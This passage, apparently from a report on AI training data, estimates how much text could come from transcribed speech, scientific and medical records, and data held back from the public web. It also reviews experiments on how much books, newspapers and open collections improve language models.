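Those results are for English documents, and accuracy is likely to be lower for damaged pages, unusual scripts and languages with little training data. Older software tends to produce obvious nonsense when it makes mistakes, but a language model may replace an unreadable name with a plausible one, which neither a spelling check nor an automatic quality score would detect. Such errors matter little when a model is learning the general style of 18th-century letters, but a lot if it is supposed to learn who wrote them.

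## How much recorded speech could be turned into text?

People say far more than they write, but they record very little of what they say. The earlier figure of about 115T spoken words a day worldwide assumes 16,000 words per person, from a 2007 study of mostly college students. A larger replication, *Are Women Really (Not) More Talkative Than Men?* (Tidwell, Danvers et al., 2025), analyzed 631,030 recordings of the sound around 2,197 people. Men averaged 11,950 words a day and women 13,349, and individuals ranged from under 100 to over 120,000. At about 12,700 words per person, the worldwide total falls to 93T words a day.

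Even that may be too high. *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026) found that daily speech fell by 338 words each year between 2005 and 2019. Starting from 16,000, that would leave about 11,300 by 2019, so 12,700 is probably the average for the whole period. The lower number gives about 82T words a day. All the samples came from the United States and Europe, and nobody knows whether people elsewhere talk as much.

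Most of the 1% that Educating Silicon counts as recorded is email and instant messages. Recorded speech is easier to count in hours. At 140 words a minute, an hour of continuous talk is 8,400 words, or about 10,500 tokens.

### YouTube

Public videos count here because their speech is not on the web as text. A crawler that saves a YouTube page gets the title and description but not what anyone says in the video. Captions supply only some of the missing text. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that more than half of all videos have no caption data.

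YouTube did not say how many videos it had until 2025, so researchers estimated the number by guessing video addresses. YouTube appears to pick each video's identifier at random from 18.4 quintillion possibilities. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried random identifiers until they had found about 10,000 videos. They made 1.87 billion wrong guesses for each video they found, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*.

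18.4 quintillion ÷ 1.87 billion ≈ 9.9 billion videos at the end of 2022

By mid-2024, the team estimated that YouTube had about 15 billion videos. When YouTube announced in April 2025 that people had uploaded over 20 billion, the researchers ran their program again the next day and estimated 19.4 billion public videos, which suggests the method works well.

Educating Silicon used 14.7 billion videos and assumed that a quarter contain useful speech:

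14.7 billion × 25% × 615 seconds ÷ 60 × 140 words ≈ 5.3T words

The average of 615 seconds is misleading because the median video lasts only 64 seconds. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) reports that English videos have a mean length of 635 seconds and a median of 119. Half of them last two minutes or less, and these account for at most 4% of the total time. The 12% that run longer than 20 minutes account for at least 60%. Hindi videos are much shorter, with a mean of 196 seconds and a median of 29.

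This makes the 25% assumption less secure. In the 2023 sample, 54% of videos had speech in the first minute and 18% showed a person talking to the camera, and Educating Silicon chose a value between the two. But these are shares of videos, and the estimate requires a share of hours. A quarter is too low if the long videos are mostly lectures, religious services and meetings, and too high if they are mostly music and video game footage without speech.

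In the newest count, the research firm Omdia found that YouTube had 29 billion videos at the end of 2025, with a total length of 280,000 years, or 2.45 billion hours (Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026)). That is almost twice as many videos as in mid-2024, but their total length is only about 6% more than the 2.3 billion hours that Zuckerman and McGrady calculated then.

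The two counts are hard to reconcile, because the 14 billion added videos would have to average just 34 seconds. Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, make up over 90% of new uploads, according to Omdia (IBC). If the other tenth were of ordinary length, about 558 seconds, they alone would bring the average to 56 seconds. The number of videos may also be too high, because it implies about 38 million uploads a day since April 2025, while YouTube reported just over 20 million. If the added videos averaged five minutes, the total would be 3.5 billion hours.

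If a quarter of the 2.45 to 3.5 billion hours contain speech, they hold 5T to 7T words. Varying that share from 18% to 54% widens the range to between 4T and 16T. Some of the newer speech is not human, since Omdia lists AI-generated videos among the main causes of YouTube's growth.

### TikTok, podcasts and broadcasting

TikTok has many more videos than YouTube, but they are much shorter. Educating Silicon estimated that TikTok had 250 billion videos in 2024 and was adding 70 billion a year. It assumed that videos average 35 to 40 seconds and that 18% contain speech, which gave 3.7 trillion words.

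Newer measurements change both inputs. Part of a TikTok identifier records the second when someone posted the video, which lets researchers look for every post from a chosen moment. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) collected over 99% of the posts from one full hour and from one minute of each hour of a day. They first estimated 117 million posts for that day in April 2024, and the journal version, *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026), raised this to 269 million, with an average length of about 20 seconds. At that rate TikTok has gained roughly another 250 billion videos since 2024:

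500 billion × 20 seconds ÷ 60 × 18% × 140 words ≈ 4.2T words

The videos' shorter length almost offsets their larger number. This total includes videos that users have since deleted or made private, so less is still available.

Podcasts add much less. About 100 million episodes of 40 minutes each come to 0.56T words, and some of them are also on YouTube. Television adds even less because each hour is expensive to make. British broadcasters produce 27,000 hours of domestic programs a year, and 50 years at that rate would be about 10 billion words. Educating Silicon guesses that all the television archives a developer could obtain hold 50 billion words.

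Radio stations broadcast a great deal of speech but seem to have kept little of it. There are 44,000 to 66,000 stations, and about 15% of their output is talk. If each talk station produced ten hours of new material a day, they would broadcast 200 to 300 billion words a year. The blog Educating Silicon gives 160 billion, which is lower than these inputs imply. The largest archives it found, those of the BBC and the British Library, have a few million items, and it guesses that 500 billion words survive across many small collections.

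| Source | Main inputs | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2.45 to 3.5 billion hours, a quarter with speech | 6T | 7.5T |
| TikTok | 500 billion videos of 20 seconds, 18% with speech | 4.2T | 5T |
| Instagram Reels | Assumed to be similar to TikTok | 4T | 5T |
| Podcasts | 100 million episodes of 40 minutes | 0.56T | 0.7T |
| Radio | Surviving recordings, a guess | 0.5T | 0.6T |
| Television | Obtainable archives, a guess | 0.05T | 0.06T |
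| **Total** | | **15T** | **19T** |

The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, mostly because the shares of speech are uncertain. It equals about four hours of the world's conversation. In tokens, it is about 4% of the unfiltered indexed web and less than the largest disclosed training sets. Villalobos and colleagues give a much larger figure for web video, 1,350T tokens, but they convert whole videos into an equivalent amount of text, and the spoken words are only a small part of that.

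### Calls, meetings and hearings

Far more speech happens in private. Educating Silicon estimates 13.5 billion phone calls a day, with about a minute of talk in each after removing spam and time on hold. That is 1.9T words a day, so eight days of calls contain as many words as all the public recordings in the table. A year of calls would be about 860T tokens, more than the indexed web.

Phone companies don't normally keep the audio of calls. The known exception is government surveillance. From 2011, the US National Security Agency stored 30 days of calls for entire countries, including the Bahamas and Afghanistan. Educating Silicon calculates that an agency that kept a tenth of the world's calls for a year would have about 70T words, but there is no evidence that any agency does this.

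Businesses record customer service calls. If Spirit Airlines' 30.9 million calls averaged five minutes at 140 words a minute, they would contain about 27 billion tokens. The earlier estimate was slightly higher because it assumed 150 words a minute. About 555 companies with as many calls could fill a 15-trillion-token training set, compared with the 1,200 needed to fill it with email and chat, so recorded calls may be the largest store of words at companies that serve the public.

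Other recordings are harder to count, but the figure of 10,500 tokens an hour sets rough limits:

- **Online meetings.** A company that recorded 1,000 hours a week would collect about 0.55 billion tokens a year. It would take some 1,800 such companies to produce 1T tokens a year.
- **Courts.** If 10,000 courtrooms each kept ten years of audio, at 1,000 hours a year, they would have about 1T tokens.
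- **Parliaments.** Two hundred parliaments with 50 years of recordings each, also at 1,000 hours a year, would have 0.1T. Many already publish a written record of their debates, which makes the audio less useful as a source of new text.
- **Oral history.** A million two-hour interviews would come to 0.02T tokens. Their main value is that they preserve the words of people who wrote little.

The numbers of courtrooms, hours and interviews are assumptions, and most of them are generous.

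Wearable recorders could change these totals more than any archive. A person who speaks 12,700 words a day says about 4.6 million a year, and Educating Silicon estimates that a person also hears about 5 million. A device worn all day that captured both would collect about 12 million tokens a year, and a million wearers would produce 12T, more than the estimate for all the speech on YouTube. The real yield would be lower, because people take the devices off and two wearers in conversation record the same words. The people they talk to may also not want to be recorded.

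### Accuracy, cost and what text leaves out

The standard measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate depends heavily on the recording. When OpenAI released its Whisper software in 2022, the best version had an error rate of about 3% on audiobooks, 14% to 18% on telephone conversations, and over a third on meetings recorded with one distant microphone. OpenAI had trained it on 98 languages but listed only 57 as supported, because the error rate was above 50% in the others. Newer software makes fewer errors, but noisy rooms and languages with few recordings are still harder to transcribe.

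Ordinary YouTube videos are difficult to transcribe because people talk over each other, play music in the background, use cheap microphones and switch languages mid-conversation. McGrady and colleagues used Whisper to identify the language of each video and asked speakers of four languages to check a sample of the results. They kept only the videos for which Whisper's confidence was high enough to be reliable, which were 86% of the Spanish videos but only 36% of the English ones. The researchers suspect that the many accents of English and the popularity of English songs explain the difference. Software that can't identify the language of a video is unlikely to transcribe it well.

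Transcription is cheap. In 2023 OpenAI charged 0.6 cents a minute for Whisper, or 36 cents an hour. That comes to $34 per million tokens of continuous speech, compared with $220 per million tokens for buying and scanning used books. At OpenAI's price, transcribing the hours of YouTube that contain speech would cost roughly $220 million to $315 million, and a developer running Whisper on its own computers could probably do it for less. Finding those hours among billions of videos would add to the cost.

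A transcript also loses some of what a recording contains. Zuckerman and McGrady list inflection, the presence of several speakers, and everything visible on the screen. Without speaker labels, an argument between two people can look like one person contradicting themselves. Sarcasm may read as sincere, and a repair video in which someone says "now turn this one" makes little sense without the picture. Developers can avoid some of these losses by training on the sound and images directly, but then a word count no longer measures how much data they have.

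### What AI companies have transcribed

In the best-documented case, The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4 (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*), and had built Whisper for this purpose. The Times also reported that Google had transcribed YouTube videos, possibly violating their creators' copyrights (Fortune, 2024).

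A million hours of video yields little text by pretraining standards. Even if people talked without a pause in every video, the transcripts would total about 10.5 billion tokens. Educating Silicon puts GPT-4's training set at about 6.5 trillion tokens, based on an unconfirmed estimate, so the transcripts would have been less than 0.2% of it. OpenAI may have wanted them because conversation is scarce in web text, or because it was running short of good English text.

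YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said a few days before the report that transcribing videos for AI training would be a "clear violation" of the site's policies. Google owns YouTube, so it can get the videos without scraping the site. Daoud Jackson, an analyst at Omdia, told the Cyprus Mail that YouTube's content is the backbone of the video data Google uses to train its Gemini models.

Other developers now find the videos harder to collect. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, which they attribute partly to companies scraping it for training data. YouTube has also changed how it delivers videos, which often breaks a widely used free download tool. The researchers use that tool to draw their random samples, so the restrictions also make it harder to track how much speech YouTube holds.

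## How much scientific and medical data could be used?

Researchers write carefully and other researchers check their work, so scientific papers make attractive training data. By the standards of the web, though, there are few of them. Educating Silicon started from a 2014 estimate of 114 million English-language papers online, raised it to 140 million to include other languages, and added 4 to 5 million papers for each year since. That gave about 180 million papers by 2024, with an average length of 4,500 words:

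180 million papers × 4,500 words ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1T tokens

This is about 3% of a 30-trillion-token training set. New papers add roughly 25 billion tokens a year, about as much text as Google bought from Spirit Airlines.

Much of this text is behind paywalls. *The State of OA* (Piwowar, Priem and colleagues, 2018) estimated that at least 28% of all papers, and 45% of those published in 2015, were free to read. Shadow libraries hold about 100 million papers, but downloading them carries the same legal risk as downloading pirated books. Nearly all papers are also PDFs, so developers have to extract the text with software that often garbles equations and tables.

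### Notebooks, theses and results nobody wrote up

Researchers write a great deal that they never publish. The next table gives rough totals. The number of papers comes from Educating Silicon. The largest commercial database of theses holds about 5 million, so there are at least that many. UNESCO counted 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018. The other inputs are assumptions.

| Material | Inputs | Tokens |
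|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 180 million, 4,500 words each | 1T |
| Theses | 5 million, 50,000 words each | 0.3T |
| Company reports on clinical trials | 100,000, 1,000 pages each, 300 words a page | 0.04T |
| Laboratory notebooks | 8.9 million researchers, 200 words a working day, ten years | 5T |

The notebook estimate is the weakest. Many researchers, such as mathematicians and economists, don't keep notebooks, and many notebooks exist only on paper. A notebook entry that lists sample numbers and temperatures also means little without the accompanying measurements. A total of 1T to 2T may be more accurate. Notebooks are interesting mainly because they record failed attempts, which papers usually leave out.

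Some failed studies are never written up. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 survey experiments run through one American research program, including those that were never published. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the missing papers were therefore never written, so there is no text for a buyer to acquire.

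The data behind published papers also disappears. Vines and colleagues (2014), in *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, asked for the data behind 516 biology papers that were 2 to 22 years old. Among papers whose researchers said what had happened to the data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age, which cuts them to about a sixth of their starting value over ten years.

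Promises to share data don't help much. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak requested the data behind 1,792 papers that had offered to share it on request. They received it for about 7%. Some of the other researchers may still have their data but not answer emails from strangers, so the 7% figure measures access more than loss.

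### Why raw data has no natural size in tokens

Instruments produce far more data than researchers write, but it is hard to measure in tokens. A human genome, for example, is about 3.1 billion DNA letters long. Sequencing machines make mistakes, so laboratories usually read each position about 30 times, which produces over 90 billion letters. But one person's genome differs from the standard reference at only 4 to 5 million places. The same genome could therefore count as over 90 billion, 3.1 billion or 4 to 5 million units, depending on whether one counts the raw readings, the finished sequence or the differences.

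Forecasts in bytes usually count something close to the raw readings. In *Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?*, Stephens and colleagues (2015) predicted that by 2025 laboratories would have sequenced the genomes of between 100 million and 2 billion people, and that genomics would need 2 million to 40 million terabytes of new storage a year.

Public sequencing data seems to have grown much more slowly than forecast. *Logan* (Chikhi et al., 2024) processed everything in the Sequence Read Archive, the largest public collection of raw sequencing data, which held 50 quadrillion letters at the end of 2023. At one byte per letter, that is 50,000 terabytes, a fortieth of the low end of the forecast for a single year, even though the archive had been growing for well over a decade. The forecast could still be right, because hospitals and companies keep much of their sequencing private and don't publish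 totals. But they would have to store at least forty times the whole public archive every year, which is hard to believe when large national projects have each sequenced only hundreds of thousands of people.

Physicists at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, discard most of their data before storing it. The detectors register up to a billion collisions a second, and electronics select a few thousand to keep. The size of the archive therefore depends on what the physicists chose to look for, as well as on how much the machine could record.

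### What a model learns from DNA

The clearest example of a model trained on such data is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released with the chip company Nvidia and several universities. Brixi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained it like a language model, except that each token is one letter of DNA. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3T letters of bacterial, plant, animal and other genomes. The team left out viruses that infect animals and plants to guard against misuse.

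Pretraining only trains the model to predict the next letter, but this is useful for medicine. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so they are rare in surviving genomes. To judge a mutation, a researcher gives the model the normal and altered sequences and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. A mutation that makes the sequence much less probable is more likely to cause disease. Evo 2 can sort harmful from harmless mutations this way, including in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, without any training on that task.

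The 9.3T letters are less than 0.02% of the public archive of raw readings, mostly because the archive contains the same genomes many times over. So the gap between raw and useful data is larger for DNA sequencing than for the web.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a much smaller collection of roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. At about 300 amino acids per protein, the collection contains roughly 50 million amino acids, fewer than the number of tokens in Spirit Airlines' help desk tickets. AlphaFold 2 also used much larger databases of proteins whose shapes were unknown, but it could not have learned to predict shapes without the measured structures.

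### Does this help a general language model?

Villalobos and colleagues list transfer from fields with plentiful data as one of three ways to overcome a shortage of text, along with synthetic data and more efficient use of existing text. The best evidence for transfer comes from code. In the repetition experiments described earlier, adding code to the training set could make up for losing as much as 75% of the ordinary text. However, code is an easy case for transfer because programmers fill it with English names and comments.

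Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of data in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, training over 250 models on combinations of text, code, images, speech and written descriptions of molecules. In small models, different kinds of data often competed for the same capacity. In larger models, some combinations helped each other, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text together did better than separate models for each. Transfer between kinds of data is therefore possible, but speech and text share a language, so this result may not extend to DNA and English, which have almost nothing in common.

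There is no good evidence that training on genomes makes a model better at writing, reasoning or office work. Researchers have connected DNA models to language models so that users can ask questions about a DNA sequence in English, but this adds an ability in biology without improving the general model. Scientific measurements are therefore better treated as training data for specialized models than as extra tokens for general ones.

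### How much is in health records?

Health records are probably the largest guarded collection of information about individual people. They consist mainly of coded entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and notes that doctors and nurses write in ordinary language.

The notes are by far the larger part in tokens. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, counted 104 million notes about 1.96 million patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The notes contained 33 billion words, but half of the text repeated what someone had already written about the same patient, largely because clinicians copy old notes into new ones. That leaves about 8,400 distinct words per patient. Applying this to 300 million patients, about the number in the largest American collection of records, gives:

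300 million patients × 8,400 words ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3T tokens

The figure could be too high, because a university hospital treats sicker people than average, or too low, because the study covered only six years. If the rest of the world holds two or three times as much, the total is about 10T tokens, a third of a large training set. Most of the notes would still contain names and other personal details.

### The models trained on Epic's records

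Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their records. It also runs Cosmos, a shared database of de-identified records contributed by its customers. In August 2025 Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients, 16.3 billion visits and other encounters, and 310 health systems. Epic makes the data available only to organizations that contribute records.

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models called Comet on part of this database. They used the records of 118 million patients from 2012 to 2025, leaving out the written notes. They turned each patient's record into a chronological list of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and other events, with tokens for the time that passed between them. The lists contained 115 billion events, or 151 billion tokens. The average patient's coded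 record was therefore about 1,280 tokens long, roughly as many tokens as three or four pages of a novel.

Comet predicts the next event the way a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke within three years, researchers give it the patient's history and have it generate many possible futures. The estimate is the share of those futures that include a stroke. Researchers can use the same futures to estimate other things, such as how often the patient will visit an emergency room, without training a separate model for each.

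Waxler and colleagues compared the Comet models with conventional models trained for each of 78 tasks. The largest Comet model, with a billion parameters, generally matched or beat the conventional ones. It did better on most outcomes for patients starting a new diabetes drug and on half of the outcomes for high blood pressure. It did worse on every diagnosis task for patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.

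Scores improved steadily as the models grew, but the largest needed 1.7 trillion training tokens, so it was trained on the same records about 11 times. Most of the researchers work for Epic, and all the patients came from hospitals that use its software, so the results don't show how well the model would do elsewhere.

Epic has since renamed the series Curiosity and released a larger version. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) adds data on 49 million children, along with blood pressure, weight, drug doses and recorded deaths. One pass through the data is now about 320 billion tokens, double the earlier figure. Part of that increase comes from describing the same patients in more detail, so a token count is only a loose measure of this kind of data.

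The new version has 4.3 billion parameters. Nagarathnam and colleagues found that, with a better training method, the ideal ratio was about 75 tokens of data per parameter, down from about 1,000 for the earlier series. At that ratio, one pass through Cosmos is just enough to train a model of this size. Training a much larger model would require repeating the data or using the notes. Even the biggest pool of coded records is therefore enough for only a small model by the standards of language models.

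The new model's scores are given as AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had an event above one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.74 to 0.79 when predicting new asthma diagnoses in children, similar to its score for adults. It scored 0.82 to 0.94 when predicting deaths in several settings. It was worse at predicting sickle cell crises in children (0.82 to 0.85) than in adults (0.92). Its errors on laboratory values were 18% to 46% smaller than its predecessor's.

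Hospitals reliably record deaths on their premises, but they may not hear about a patient who dies at home. When a record stops, a model can't be used to determine whether the patient died, moved or stayed healthy, and making the model larger doesn't fix this. Nagarathnam and colleagues call for further tests on patient subgroups and in new settings, and for trials of whether the predictions help in practice.

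Other groups have used much smaller collections. *TWICE* (2026) lists the model Delphi-2M, trained on data from 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a British research project, and another model trained on data from 1.7 million patients of the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston.

### Foresight and the English health records

England's National Health Service (NHS) has records for almost the whole population, which no American company can match. Researchers at King's College London and University College London first tried a model called Foresight at two NHS hospital trusts, then trained a new version on national data, according to King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs*. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the national data covers 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. That is about 175 events per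 person, compared with almost 1,000 in the Comet data. The case study calls the dataset "broad but shallow", and the researchers hoped to add notes, blood tests and scans.

Computing power was not an obstacle. The model has 243 million parameters and was trained in four days on eight graphics chips, according to *Foresight*, a presentation by one of the researchers (Ellershaw, 2025). Renting those chips for four days would cost around a thousand dollars. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied the computers but could not see the data or the model, which both stayed inside NHS England's secure system.

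The difficulty was permission, because family doctors had shared their patients' records for COVID-19 research and, according to Ellershaw's slides, the data was available only for that purpose. The project's evaluation did concern COVID-19, including the risk of about 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after an infection. But the doctors' representatives had not known that anyone was training an AI model on the records. On May 29, 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator.

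NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The doctors complained that patients had shared information for one purpose and researchers appeared to have used it for another. They did not argue that the model was harmful or that data had leaked. Because a model that predicts 1,500 diseases can easily be described as either COVID-19 research or something much broader, the dispute would have been hard to avoid without asking first.

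The project was still paused in late 2026. The researchers published a preprint that August. The campaign group medConfidential, a harsh critic of the project, quotes it in *The Adolescent Health Study*. By the time access stopped, the researchers had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full dataset, and scored their predictions. They had not yet asked to take the scores out of the secure system, so nobody outside it knows how accurate Foresight is. medConfidential adds in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the team has not submitted the project for approval.

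According to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026), the government has since told NHS England to share the underlying COVID-19 data from family doctors for wider research to which participants have consented. This probably doesn't help Foresight, which used the records of nearly everyone in England without asking each of them.

### State programs to open scientific data

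The largest government effort to make scientific data available to AI is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The US Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, leads it. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The executive order told the department to build a secure platform on which researchers could train scientific models on federal datasets. The department had 120 days to choose a first set of data and plan how to add more from other agencies, universities and approved companies. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It also funded an American Science Cloud to host data and models.

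By late 2026 the Genesis Mission had mostly announced projects. The Department of Energy selected nearly 300 in July, and the first year's total was 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The program is valued at $5 billion, with several agencies contributing (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). NASA joined in July (NASA, 2026). These figures measure spending and activity, not how many more terabytes or tokens developers can now use.

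Opening all of the national laboratories' archives would add little text, because they hold mostly measurements and simulations, which suit specialized models like Evo 2. The main exception is the laboratories' technical reports. A million reports of 10,000 words each would come to about 12 billion tokens, half as much text as Spirit Airlines sold.

The European Health Data Space, an EU law that took effect in 2025, will let researchers and companies apply to use patients' health records for purposes that include training algorithms. Most of the provisions allowing this don't apply until 2029.

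## Does a token of non-public data teach a model as much as a token from the web?

On some tests, models have learned somewhat more per token from books and newspapers than from ordinary web text, but the advantage shrinks as models train on more text. Email and chat probably teach models less than web pages do when used directly as training text, but they may be more useful as raw material for practice tasks, in which a model attempts work that an employee once did.

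Researchers measure the value of a dataset by training two models that differ only in whether they saw it, then comparing their scores. AI companies call this an ablation. Adding the dataset also gives one model more text, so the fairest test gives the other model an equal amount of different text.

The value of new text depends on how much the model has already read. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the part of the loss that more data can remove is proportional to

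1 ÷ D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. Going from 1T to 2T tokens cuts this part by about 18%. Going from 30T to 31T cuts it by 0.9%, and since it is already much smaller by then, the reduction is only about a fiftieth as large. A trillion private tokens would therefore do little for a large model if they taught it the same things as the web. The formula treats all tokens alike, so it can't show whether some kinds teach more.

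How much a text teaches a model also depends on what the model has already read. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far individual texts moved a model toward its final state. They used 154 saved copies of the model from each of 18 training runs of open models. Each run covered 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. Literature helped more early in training, and texts on science and computing helped more later. Near the end, 8% to 10% of the sampled texts pushed the model away from its final state, compared with about 1% or less in the first half.

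This method uses the finished model as its standard, so it can't show that a different mix of texts would have produced a better model. It is also least accurate early in training, which weakens the result for literature. But the result fits the general pattern that the same page can be more useful to one model than to another.

### Books and newspapers in Norway

The fullest public experiment comes from Norway. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov et al., 2024) measured how training on copyrighted books and newspapers affects a model. Norwegian publishers had complained to the government about AI training, and the culture ministry wanted evidence for a compensation scheme. The National Library could supply the text because it has digitized almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

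The team built a base dataset of 40 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, code, government reports and older books and newspapers. They then added the protected material to make an extended dataset of 82 billion words. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset for 256 billion tokens, about three passes through the base set and two through the extended one. Across 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summaries and quiz questions, the extended model scored 6.73% higher on average.

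Books and newspapers may not account for all of the improvement, since they make up only 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. Much of the rest is probably text in other languages, because the team added more of it to keep the balance between languages the same.

To compare types of text, the researchers trained the base model for another 10,000 steps, about 40 billion tokens, on one part of the protected material at a time.

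| Material in the extra training | Words available | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 billion | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers raised scores about twice as much as nonfiction books for the same amount of training. Some of the tasks, such as judging professional reviews, resemble journalism, which may have helped the newspaper-trained model. The base model was not trained for the extra 10,000 steps, so some of each gain may come from longer training.

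Training on fiction lowered the average test score, but the model wrote more varied text. The tests did not measure creative writing or the ability to follow a plot, and de la Rosa and colleagues want new tests that do.

The team also repeated the main comparison with Mistral 7B, an existing model already trained mostly on English text, and the protected material made very little difference. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the total amount of text may matter more than its quality, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar material. Training all the models on about 5,000 sample instructions and answers also narrowed the gap. A developer whose model was trained on 30T tokens is much closer to the Mistral case, so the 6.73% gain is probably near the most it could expect from books and newspapers.

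### Meta's own tests of books

Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books, and the case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, revealed some of the company's own experiments with training data. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta first downloaded the shadow library LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether its books were worth using, and planned to license those books or similar ones if they were. Meta (2025) told the court that such experiments are standard practice and help researchers find both data that improves a model and data that harms it.

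Business Insider reported in *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025) that Meta replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. A mix of science, technology and fiction books raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5%, and fiction alone raised it by 6%. Scores on SIQA, a test about social situations, rose by up to 5.5%.

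The computer scientist Nick Vincent told Business Insider that the gains show how much models depend on particular texts. He pointed to a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*. But BoolQ normally supplies a passage containing the answer, so the books may have improved the model's reading comprehension more than its knowledge of Tolkien.

Differences in method could explain why fiction helped in Meta's tests and hurt in the Norwegian ones. Meta mixed the books into a larger training set, while the Norwegian team used only novels in the last stage of training, which may have weakened what the model had learned from other text. Meta's gains also come from two tests, while the Norwegian average covers 28 tasks.

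Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that books are especially valuable for training. Most web pages are short, while a book keeps one style and structure over hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to use long stretches of text at once. *Stacked from One* (2026) offers some support. Among its models adapted to handle longer texts, those trained without the pirated collection Books3 predicted text less well. But one of the three test sets consists of old novels, so models trained on books had an advantage there.

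The writers suing Meta had to argue that their books were valuable but that Meta could have managed without stealing them. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) points out that Meta also built versions of its models without LibGen, and says that piracy made the models only "marginally better". A 5% gain could be called either valuable or marginal. Meta valued books enough to discuss spending up to $100 million on licenses, but it stopped negotiating after finding that LibGen already had most of the books on offer.

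Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in June 2025 because the authors had presented no evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books. He wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. He rejected the warning that such rulings would halt AI development because he thought companies would find a way to pay for works they really need. Claims that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them were still pending in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

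### Open collections against filtered web text

Another way to judge non-web material is to train on public documents of the same kinds. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of out-of-copyright or openly licensed text. The 30 sources include research papers, patents, court opinions, old books and transcripts of 470,000 hours of YouTube videos. Only a small part comes from ordinary web pages, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for the libraries, archives and recordings that developers might still acquire.

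The team filtered the collection, removed duplicates and gave more weight to sources that had produced better models in small trials. It then trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The Common Pile model beat models trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test. One of those collections, Common Corpus, is almost the same size but has much less English text, a disadvantage on English tests.

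FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of web pages, gave the best model on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of school and scientific knowledge, but significantly worse on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues note that scores on one of the common-sense tests depend on text about hobbies, sports and personal life. Their collection mostly lacks such text, and adding a million old library books would not supply it.

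Larger models gave similar results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1T tokens from the Common Pile beat 2023 models with the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and it did particularly well on code. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36T tokens, did better on most tests, so having much more text can matter more than the kind of text.

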